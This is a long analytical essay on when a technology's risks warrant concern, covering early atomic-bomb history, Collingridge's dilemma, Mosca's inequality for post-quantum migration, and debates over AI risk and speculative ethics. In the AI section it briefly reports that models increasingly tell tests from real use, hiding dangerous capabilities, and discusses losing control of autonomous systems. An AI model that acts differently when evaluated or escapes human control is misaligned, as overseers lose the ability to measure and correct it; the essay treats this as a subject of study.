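# How to judge whether a technology's risks warrant concern before it is fully deployed

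## What readiness, progress and threshold mean, and why timing is hard

People who fund, build or regulate a new technology usually have to judge its harm before they have seen much of it. Technology assessment, arms control and the newer field of AI governance all deal with this problem. People in these fields disagree about whether concern is warranted once a technology works, once people rely on it, once it has hurt someone, or at some point before any of these. They disagree partly because they treat several properties of a technology as one, even though those properties can change separately.

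### The terms

A technology's *capability* is what it can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Its *readiness* is how close it is to working dependably in its intended setting. *Deployment* is the release of a technology for real use, and it is full when use is widespread and routine. *Diffusion* is the technology's spread through firms, institutions and habits after release, which can take much longer than the release.

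A *trajectory* is the direction and speed at which a capability has been changing. An *incremental advance* is an improvement in degree, such as lower cost or greater speed or reliability, that adds no new kind of function. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a harm becomes possible or practical. Incremental advances can carry a technology over a threshold. For example, a plant that separates slightly more bomb material each month is advancing incrementally, but it crosses a threshold when it has produced enough for a bomb.

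The standard scale for readiness comes from NASA, the American space agency, which grades technologies on nine technology readiness levels:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. Someone has formulated a concept or an application.
3. Analysis and experiment have shown that the critical function can work.
4. Components work together in a laboratory.
5. Components work in a relevant environment.
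6. A model or prototype of the system works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype works in the operational environment, which for NASA is space.
8. The finished system has passed its qualification tests.
9. The system has flown successful missions.

The scale measures only engineering maturity, not the pace of development or the potential for harm. A technology may stay at level 2 for a century or leave it within a year, and a harmless device can have the same score as a catastrophic one.

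### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1940

The early history of the atomic bomb shows that a technology can give grounds for concern well before it is ready. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science on the transmutation of elements. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature* signed A. F., summarised his warning to people who hoped to draw power from such changes that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Other versions of the remark survive. In one, Rutherford spoke only of the means and knowledge then available. In another, he added that he thought commercially useful control of atomic energy was unlikely ever to come. The narrower version judged readiness correctly, but the wider one was a forecast that proved wrong.

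The *Nature* report also gives a fair picture of how the field was progressing. Physicists had first knocked a proton out of a nitrogen nucleus in 1919. By 1933 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton were breaking up light nuclei with protons at 700 kilovolts. A. F. was certain that the neutron, discovered only a year and a half earlier, would become a powerful research tool.

That autumn the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read Rutherford's remark in the newspapers. He later recalled that he was crossing a London street when he realized that if an element split when struck by a neutron, and gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He understood the mechanism but did not know which element would work. He wrongly suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was in error. In 1934 he applied for a patent that included the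 idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain such a reaction. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing part in January 1939, when they published evidence that neutrons turn uranium into barium, an element little more than half its weight. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch recognised that the nucleus was splitting, and Frisch named the process fission. Most physicists still did not think it could produce a bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons before a chain reaction can build. Adding water to slow the neutrons might help the reaction, but a slow reaction blows its container apart before it can release much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

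In early 1940 Frisch asked his Birmingham colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, the isotope that makes up the other 0.7 per cent. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) gave the British government their answer. They assumed that almost every collision between a fast neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus causes fission. Using their value for the fission cross-section (the effective target area of a nucleus), they calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting one. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that radius with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre weighs about 600 grams. The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second, compared with every ten-thousandth of a second at best in the slow reaction.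 Much of the energy would therefore be released before the metal flew apart.

The figure was far too low. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, some 77 times as much. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error to the cross-section, which the two men took as 10 barns. The best value today is 1.2. Critical mass is proportional to the cube of the critical radius, so an error in the cross-section leads to a much larger error in the mass. Yet *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an earlier paper by Reed, calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". That seems right for the decision at hand, which depended on whether an industrial state could produce enough material, because tens of kilograms was still within reach.

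It is less clear what estimate the memorandum replaced. Shifman (2020), in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, a popular retelling, contrasts the 600 grams with tons of ordinary uranium. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) follows the physicist Hans Bethe, who recalled a pre-war estimate of several tons for uranium-235 itself. Frisch and Peierls wrote that nobody seemed to have seriously considered nearly pure uranium-235 at all. The common claim that they cut an accepted estimate from tons to grams may therefore be inaccurate, though on either account the estimated size of a bomb fell from impractically large to portable.

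Between 1933 and March 1940, nobody had built an atomic bomb or any component of one, or separated a usable quantity of uranium-235. Readiness in the ordinary sense therefore stayed at zero, although the bomb had moved from below the bottom of NASA's scale to level 2. The grounds for concern also changed over this period. At first there was only a hope that the leading expert mocked, then a mechanism with no known material to make it work, and finally a named material and a rough estimate of the quantity needed.

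Readiness can also differ between parts of the same project, so a single score can hide a bottleneck. Chadwick applies the modern term to the wartime work and rates the uranium bomb high in technology readiness, since physicists had understood the design for years, but low in material readiness, since the factories had yet to make the uranium.

### Four grades of concern

People who ask whether a technology "warrants concern" may have different measures in mind. There are at least four, and the 1940 memorandum contains a request for each.

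Watching means gathering information. Frisch and Peierls suggested looking into the uranium mines under German control, German purchases of uranium abroad and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the chemist who had invented the best separation method. Watching takes little effort and does little harm if the worry proves unfounded, so a plausible mechanism is enough to justify it. Szilard's 1933 idea would have met that standard.

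Studying a risk means paying for research to settle a question. Frisch and Peierls wanted someone to separate a small amount of uranium-235 because that would determine the critical size, the one point on which they admitted real uncertainty. The case for study needs a definite question whose answer would change what people do next. Szilard had such a question in 1934, but he could not raise the 2,000 pounds he wanted for testing the elements one after another.

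Preparing means building protection before the harm arrives, so the case for it depends on evidence about timing. *Lead time* is the time needed to build protection, and *warning time* is the time between the first credible sign of a capability and its arrival. Frisch and Peierls argued that separating the uranium would take at least several months, so Britain would be too late if it waited to start until Germany had the bomb. They underestimated the critical mass, which made the matter look more urgent than it was. At the output they sketched, 100 grams a day from about 100,000 separating tubes, producing their estimate of 600 grams would take six days, while producing the 46 kilograms actually needed would take about fifteen months. They saw no workable shelter and recommended a British bomb as a counter-threat, which was a peculiar form of protection because it added to the danger.

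Restricting means stopping people from doing, selling or publishing something. It usually calls for the most evidence, because it burdens people who have harmed no one and everyone who would have gained from the technology. But the memorandum shows that this ordering is only a rule of thumb. It called for secrecy at once, based on theory alone, because keeping one report secret was a small burden and a rumour could not be recalled. How much evidence a measure needs depends on how great a burden it imposes and how easily it can be undone.

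The threshold for concern also depends on the size of the harm. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was only a "remote possibility" that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. The precautionary principle makes a rule of similar reasoning, holding that lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection. Fermi and Leo Szilard then disagreed about secrecy. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would work and take precautions.

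The British government studied the atomic bomb before starting full-scale preparation. A committee under the physicist G. P. Thomson, code-named MAUD, had the cross-sections measured again. According to Chadwick, in the summer of 1941 the committee estimated a likely critical mass of 9 kilograms and a pessimistic one of 43, and judged the bomb practicable.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Physicists in 1940 knew from theory what to look for. People assessing most technologies have no such guide. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued that society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". By then institutions and habits have grown up around the technology, a condition he called entrenchment.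 In one of his examples, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seems to confirm the forecast.

He put more weight on making decisions that people can correct than on better prediction. That means choosing options where mistakes can be found soon and cost little to fix. Many small units are better for this than a few huge ones, even if they are somewhat less efficient, and when nobody knows what a remedy would cost, the option with low fixed costs is safer. His examples of technologies that are hard to correct included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which took a long time to build and needed heavy capital and specialised infrastructure.

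In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. They point out that correctability was only one of his strategies. He also wanted to keep rival options alive, learn from past decisions about similar technologies, and expose experts to criticism, because he thought experts were too optimistic and too close to the organisations that commission them. Genus and Stirling therefore call for accountability to people who are usually left out of decisions about technology. They also criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the affected parties or give them influence over more powerful ones, and they concede that later writers have not solved this either.

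The atomic bomb is a hard case for Collingridge's advice. The MAUD committee worked in secret, and its rules barred even Frisch and Peierls from membership because they were refugees, though Thomson made them consultants. More fundamentally, a mistake can be corrected only if it is small enough to survive and someone can withdraw the technology afterwards. The advice is strongest for technologies that fail gradually and in the open. For a harm that arrives all at once, it mostly amounts to advice not to build the technology, and Collingridge did hold that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

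The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for artificial intelligence. AI systems gain capability quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge feared that the technology would become entrenched, whereas here the early policy may. Acting early therefore carries its own risk even when the danger is real, which is a reason to make the policy correctable as well as the technology. The report also notes that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Tests may therefore underestimate even capability,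 which seems the easiest property to measure in advance.

People disagree about what to do in the meantime, and they take three main positions. Some hold that the trajectory of a capability can justify concern, and some protective work, well before the technology is ready. Others argue that harms already under way deserve attention first, and that discussing speculative harms distracts from them. A third group would reserve strong concern until a checkpoint, an observable event such as dependable performance in real use, shows that the danger is more than a projection.

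## The case for judging by the direction and speed of progress

People who judge a technology by its trajectory compare two lengths of time: how long it will take to reach a harmful capability, and how long people will need to build protection. If protection takes longer, they hold that concern is due now, even if the technology cannot yet do anything useful. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

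1. The capability is improving at a rate that people can measure, so they can estimate when it will reach the threshold.
2. Protection takes longer to build than the warning time allows, so people who wait for a credible sign of the capability will finish too late.
3. Harm past the threshold is hard to reverse, so late protection does not make up for it.
4. Concern is therefore due once the time left is no longer than the lead time, however unready the technology is today.

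Without a measured rate of improvement, nobody could estimate even roughly when the threshold would be reached, and the argument would apply equally to any imaginable harm. If a clear sign of the capability would appear early enough to leave time to build protection, people could wait for it at no extra risk. If the harm were easy to undo, they could let the first cases happen and learn from them, as manufacturers and regulators do with most faults in most products.

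None of the premises requires the technology to be ready now. A working prototype matters only as evidence of how much time is left. Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way in 1940, when they urged Britain to start work before anyone knew of a German bomb. The conclusion is only that people should prepare. This does not by itself justify stopping work on the technology, because people may be able to build a defence without restricting it.

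### Mosca's inequality

The clearest formal version of this argument comes from cryptography. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could be recording. Many systems do this with RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can work out two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would find the primes quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that stores information in quantum states called qubits. As far as anyone knows, no existing quantum computer is large enough to run it on the numbers in everyday use. Cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" methods, based on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. Organisations now have to replace the old methods with the new ones, a process called migration.

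Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, summed up the timing problem at a workshop in 2013, as quoted in slides by the cryptography firm CryptoExperts (2016): "If x + y > z, then worry." Here x is the number of years data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break it. In the slides, z is the time until a quantum computer or any other relevant advance, so a purely mathematical discovery would also count.

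In the general argument's terms, y is the lead time and z is the time left. The extra term x is needed because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a machine can decrypt it. The secrecy of a message sent this year therefore depends on machines that engineers may build ten years from now. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) notes that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already treats such recording as a near-term concern.

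Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), migrating to new encryption takes 7 years (y), and a machine that can break the old encryption is 15 years away (z). If the organisation starts migrating today, it will still send some messages under the old encryption until year 7. The last of these must stay secret until year 17, two years after the machine arrives, so the organisation is already two years late. The messages at risk are those sent between year 5 and year 7, because older ones will no longer be sensitive by the time anyone can read them. The organisation could still avoid the loss by finishing the migration in five years.

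The result changes year for year with z:

| z, in years | Latest safe start | Messages at risk if migration starts today |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 years ago | Those sent from 2 years ago until year 7 |
| 10 | 7 years ago | Those sent from today until year 7 |
| 15 | 2 years ago | Those sent from year 5 until year 7 |
| 17 | Today | None |
| 25 | In 8 years | None |

If the machine is eight years away, some of the messages at risk have already been sent, and migration cannot protect the ones someone has copied. If it is 25 years away, the organisation could wait eight years before starting to migrate and still finish in time. The organisation can look up how long its messages must stay secret (x) in its own rules and plan the length of the migration (y) with its engineers, but it has to rely on other people's forecasts of when the machine will arrive (z).

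Organisations also differ in x and y. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives payment-card data a secrecy life of about 5 to 10 years and a migration time of months to two years where the system runs in the cloud. If z is 15 years, even a 10-year secrecy life and a two-year migration would leave three years to spare. American national-security records can stay classified for 25, 50 or 75 years, so with the same z no migration could be fast enough. Industrial control equipment may take 10 to 20 years or more to replace. The migration times in that paper are engineering estimates. A single national deadline will therefore be too early for some data and too late for other data.

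*GAUGE* (2026) replaces a single date for the machine's arrival with a probability. Mosca's inequality is then the special case in which the arrival date is known, and any official deadline implies a level of risk that whoever sets it is willing to accept. The paper tests 2035, the year the American standards agency NIST proposed for ending use of the old methods, and adds three years for migration. The implied chance of exposure is about 18 per cent for data that must stay secret for 5 years and about 83 per cent for data that must stay secret for 30 years.

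The term x is close to zero for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or authorised a payment. A forger usually needs the machine while people still rely on the signature, so the question is whether migration will finish before the machine arrives. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies this test to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. In its model, a migration that starts in 2026 finishes between 2029 and 2031, well before a machine arrives in 2035, a date the paper considers early. Migration finishes too late in the model only if the machine arrives early and the start is delayed until about 2033. The paper therefore attributes the danger to slow agreement among users rather than to the technical work.

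That reassuring result leaves out coins that nobody can move, for which y is in effect infinite. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are both vulnerable to quantum attack and dormant, some because their owners have lost the keys.

### How the estimated machine has shrunk

Nobody can observe z, but researchers can estimate how large a quantum computer the attack would need. They usually do this for RSA-2048, in which the product of the two primes is 2,048 binary digits long. Qubits make frequent errors, so the computer has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The estimates depend heavily on how well it can do this.

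*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. The earlier estimates it lists range from 170 million to 6.5 billion, under varying assumptions. Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million, with a running time of less than a week. It kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. The twentyfold reduction therefore came entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

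Most of the reduction came from needing fewer logical qubits and storing them more densely. Gidney's method replaces arithmetic on one enormous number with arithmetic on its remainders after division by many small primes, and keeps only the leading digits of the answer. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher introduced this approach in 2024, but their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. Gidney cut that to 6.5 billion. His design has about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with a little over 6,000 in the 2019 design. It stores 1,280 of them in a dense code at 430 physical qubits each and keeps 131 ready for use at 1,352 each. The processing area needs about 170,000 more, bringing the total to 897,864, which he rounds up to a million.

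The drop in the number of qubits required reflects a real improvement, though some of it might come from trading size for time, since a smaller machine usually has to run for longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a fall of only a quarter. But Gidney and Ekerå also estimated in 2019 that a slower machine, running for six days, would still need 16 million qubits. The 2025 design needs under one million for a run of about the same length.

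Gidney could see no way to cut the number by another factor of ten on the same hardware assumptions. In 2026 other researchers went lower by changing them:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate fewer than 100,000 qubits and a run of about a month. Their error-correcting codes pack many logical qubits into one block but require links between qubits that are not neighbours.
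- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives about 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. The hardware is an array of atoms, and the 10,000 in the title is not the figure for RSA.
- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error, the bit flip.

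It would be a mistake to extrapolate from the drop from 20 million qubits to 22,593. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits on a flat grid may be more feasible than the Pinnacle design, which uses fewer qubits but connects each one to ten others. Pinnacle's codes also still lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. Most of the group work at Google, which has an interest here because it builds flat-grid machines. Pappalardo and colleagues work mostly at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. Their main estimate requires a qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, they estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

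Even the conventional figures are less exact than they look. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the assumed error rate of superconducting qubits with measured rates. The median requirement for RSA-2048 rises to about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the top of the 90 per cent interval is about forty times the bottom. The range is wide because the resources needed for error correction climb steeply as the error rate approaches the level at which correction stops working.

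Researchers are also reducing the work the machine has to do. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using large language models to search for circuits with fewer Toffoli gates. The search brought the count below one billion, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion. The reduction affects the machine's running time more directly than its size.

These numbers don't give a date, because the time left also depends on how quickly engineers can build larger machines with fewer errors. A target one twentieth the size need not be twenty times nearer. But the estimates do show that z can shorten without visible progress in hardware. In 2019 an official might have set a deadline by asking when someone would build a machine with 20 million qubits. By 2025 that target was out of date, even if no laboratory had improved its machine.

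### The official dates

Governments have shortened their timetables. In May 2022 the Biden administration set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets earlier dates for the most important federal systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, these systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier deadline for keys fits the inequality, because recorded traffic mainly endangers secrets rather than signatures.

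The date of 2035 has not gone away. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* describes a memorandum of 24 June from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. It keeps 2035 for the remaining systems, leaves out national security systems and gives agencies 120 days to submit plans. In October, as Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reported, NIST advised agencies on how to put their most sensitive systems first. The European Union's roadmap also sets 2030 for critical infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

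By Mosca's inequality, these dates are early enough only if the secrets expire before a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The Office of Management and Budget thinks current encryption could become vulnerable within a decade. If such a computer arrived in the middle of 2036, traffic recorded just before a system changed its keys at the end of 2030 would have stayed secret for only five and a half years. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, made a similar point in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, calling 2031 "too late. Way too late."

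Gidney supports an earlier NIST draft that would discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports the draft because he would "prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". This version of the trajectory argument does not require a confident forecast, only that a fast outcome is plausible enough to plan for.

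### Why the encryption warning met little resistance

People argue about the pace and cost of migrating to quantum-resistant cryptography, but few argue that it is unnecessary, even though no quantum computer that could break current encryption is known to exist. The threshold is well defined because a machine either factors a 2,048-bit number or fails to, and as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. The harm is hardly in dispute either, since governments, banks and private users all want to keep their messages private and prevent their signatures from being forged.

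The remedy is also known. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so an agency can estimate how long the work will take and what it will cost. But the remedy is not proven. According to Techzine, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for standardisation, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. For the transition, Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

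It also helped that migrating to quantum-resistant encryption doesn't restrict the development of quantum computers. People can protect themselves from attacks on encryption without giving up the technology's benefits in chemistry and materials science. Companies such as Google and Alice & Bob can therefore urge everyone to migrate while they continue building the machines.

People were slow to act even after they agreed. Mosca gave his rule in 2013, the standards came in 2024, and the order setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 came in 2026. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), Mosca had warned that the transition would be "neither easy nor fast". Cryptocurrencies have no authority that can impose a deadline, and Babbush and colleagues expect agreement to be harder there because post-quantum methods take more resources to run.

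### The same argument about artificial intelligence

The best-known version of this argument for AI is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful, even though it adds little to what people already know from the smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

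Yudkowsky argued that no event would clearly signal that AGI was near, because experts would feel that it was far away until very late. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years, and they were slow to offer anything. He concluded that people who plan to start work when the signs become clear are waiting for signs that may never come, though he did not claim that AGI was near. This is an extreme form of the premise about warning time.

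Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, put more weight on lead time. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. This is Mosca's inequality without the x term. He observed that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because astronomers could calculate the date of an impact and nobody can do that for AGI. But it does answer people who say that a distant harm can always wait.

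All three premises appear in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others published in *Science* in May 2024. They thought that AI systems might outperform people in many critical fields in the 2020s or 2030s, and they warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, is more guarded because it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early is also a risk.

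Quantum computing may also advance without clear warning. One proposal is to track progress by solving increasingly large versions of the elliptic-curve problem that protects Bitcoin, from 6 bits up to the 256 bits used in practice. Babbush and colleagues think this could give no useful warning, because if engineers solve all their scaling problems before anyone attempts 32 bits, going from 32 to 256 might take very little time. They would treat a public demonstration at 32 bits as a possible sign that migration to quantum-resistant cryptography had already failed. They also expect developers to become more secretive, and they withheld the details of their own improved attack, publishing instead a cryptographic proof that they have it.

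Yet governments set dates for migration without waiting for such a demonstration, so the lack of an alarm cannot be the whole reason people hesitate over AI. An official deadline can partly replace an alarm, because every agency then knows that the others have to move as well. Governments could set one for encryption because they knew what the machine would do and what to install to protect against it.

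There is no agreed test for when an AI system could escape human control, and AGI has several competing definitions. Developers can define narrower thresholds, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without help, but reaching one would not show whether people could still control the system.

Most people would agree that AI that helped criminals break into hospitals would be harmful, and that losing control of powerful machines would be a disaster. People disagree about whether this loss of control is realistic. Shor's algorithm settled the corresponding question for quantum computing in 1994 by showing in advance how a large enough quantum computer would break widely used encryption. No equivalent result shows that a sufficiently capable AI system would turn against its makers.

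The quantum and AI cases differ most in the remedy. An agency replacing RSA can estimate y, the time the replacement will take, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to make a system more capable than people reliably safe. Russell takes this as a reason to start sooner, and he is right about research, because the problem may take a long time to solve. But without an estimate of y, the inequality can't be used to set a starting date. If y might be a century, people should worry at almost any value of z, and measuring progress no longer makes a difference. For AI, then, the trajectory argument supports early research more strongly than it supports any particular restriction. Some proposed restrictions would also slow AI itself, which gives its developers and users a reason to resist them that the builders of quantum computers never had.

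The comparison with encryption fits narrower dangers better. If AI systems become better at finding flaws in software, the harm is familiar, and defenders already know the basic remedy, which is to find and repair the flaws first. They can estimate how long repairs take and compare that with how fast the systems are improving, much as an agency does with its encryption.

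## The case that speculative harms draw attention from existing ones

Preparing early takes time and money that people could have spent on something else. The trajectory argument barely addresses this, because it assumes that somebody is free to start. The *distraction argument* holds that attention to speculative future harms reduces attention to existing ones. It succeeds only if concern about the future harm displaces concern about the present one, which is a question of fact, and if the displaced concern was worth more. A hospital that moves doctors from routine clinics to an epidemic, for example, has not been distracted. Critics of speculation have written a great deal about which harms matter more, but have produced much less evidence that one concern displaces the other.

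### Nordmann on "if and then"

The fullest philosophical statement of the argument came from the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the early 2000s, enthusiasts expected it to bring brain implants, machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule, and perhaps an end to ageing. Ethicists debated whether people should want these things. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann criticised both sides for treating the technology as if it were about to arrive.

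Nordmann began with the "if-and-then" statement, which starts with a technology that might be possible and goes on to a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the statement, the "if" has been dropped and the consequence looks inevitable. His sharpest example is life extension. He accepted that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He objected to a shortened version in which anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. The philosopher Rebecca Roache pointed out a year later that he named nobody who had said quite this, though he did quote the campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no distinction between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

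Another of Nordmann's examples is a 2006 argument about artificial intelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read this as a step from being unable to rule something out to treating it as likely as not. He compared it with the creationist demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as one more unproven theory. Bostrom's claim was weaker than Nordmann's reading of it, since a possibility can deserve thought even if it is much less likely than not. But the passage Nordmann quoted gives no evidence of how likely such machines were, which is what Nordmann was asking for.

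This charge rests on a distinction between physical and technical possibility. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann thought many promises about nanotechnology rested on an unexamined belief that engineers can build whatever nature allows. The distinction is useful, but it cannot settle by itself what deserves concern. A quantum computer large enough to break today's encryption is still only physically possible, as far as anyone knows, but governments have good reason to prepare for one because Shor's algorithm shows how it could break that encryption. In 2007, no comparable result supported the prospect of an end to ageing.

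Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is "a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". While ethicists discussed machines that people would control by thought, surgeons were already implanting electrodes deep in patients' brains. The treatment relieved tremor and severe depression, but it also gave doctors a disturbing influence over mood. He thought this existing treatment deserved ethicists' attention more than the imagined machines did.

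Nordmann also held that questions about enhanced human beings are unintelligible, because people can judge such beings only by values formed in their own circumstances, and the enhanced beings would live in different ones. Anyone who tries anyway has four bad options: appeal to a fixed human nature, use the present as a standard even though the question assumes it will be gone, claim to know what is good for future people, or give up judging. Enthusiasts avoid this problem by treating a person as a list of functions, such as memory or strength, and asking for more of each. Nordmann doubted that anyone could say what it would mean to improve a whole person, or whether humanity would be better off with more Gandhis.

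This last charge applies to little beyond enhancement, since nobody needs new values to see what is wrong with a bomb that destroys a city. Where the feared outcome is a catastrophe, Nordmann's case has to rest on the missing "if" and the limited supply of concern.

Nordmann did accept some forecasts, and his example was global warming. That forecast followed from a physical model and from conditions people had already created, and it did not depend on new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science. People had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and had then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody, he added, was calling for ethical reflection on life under water. But the contrast with nanotechnology is less sharp than he suggested. International lawyers now debate whether an island state keeps its statehood once the sea has covered it, and few people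 would call that debate premature.

### Roache's reply and the cost of looking ahead

Roache replied in 2008 that barring ethicists from considering speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called speculation a red herring and said people should direct their effort to whatever is most valuable. If an outcome is bad enough, she argued, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. She set aside the charge of unintelligibility because she doubted the problem existed.

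Her standard is hard to reject, but it doesn't determine how much effort a given scenario should get. That requires weighing the harm by its probability, and in 2008 nobody had a well-founded probability for mind-reading implants. Nordmann complained partly that people were relying on enthusiasm instead.

Nordmann returned to the subject with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. In 2003, researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, and complained that ethics had now moved too far ahead. The editors of one of those books had argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this overlooks the time taken from other questions.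 Remote monitoring of patients, for instance, was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals, but had received little attention from nanoethicists.

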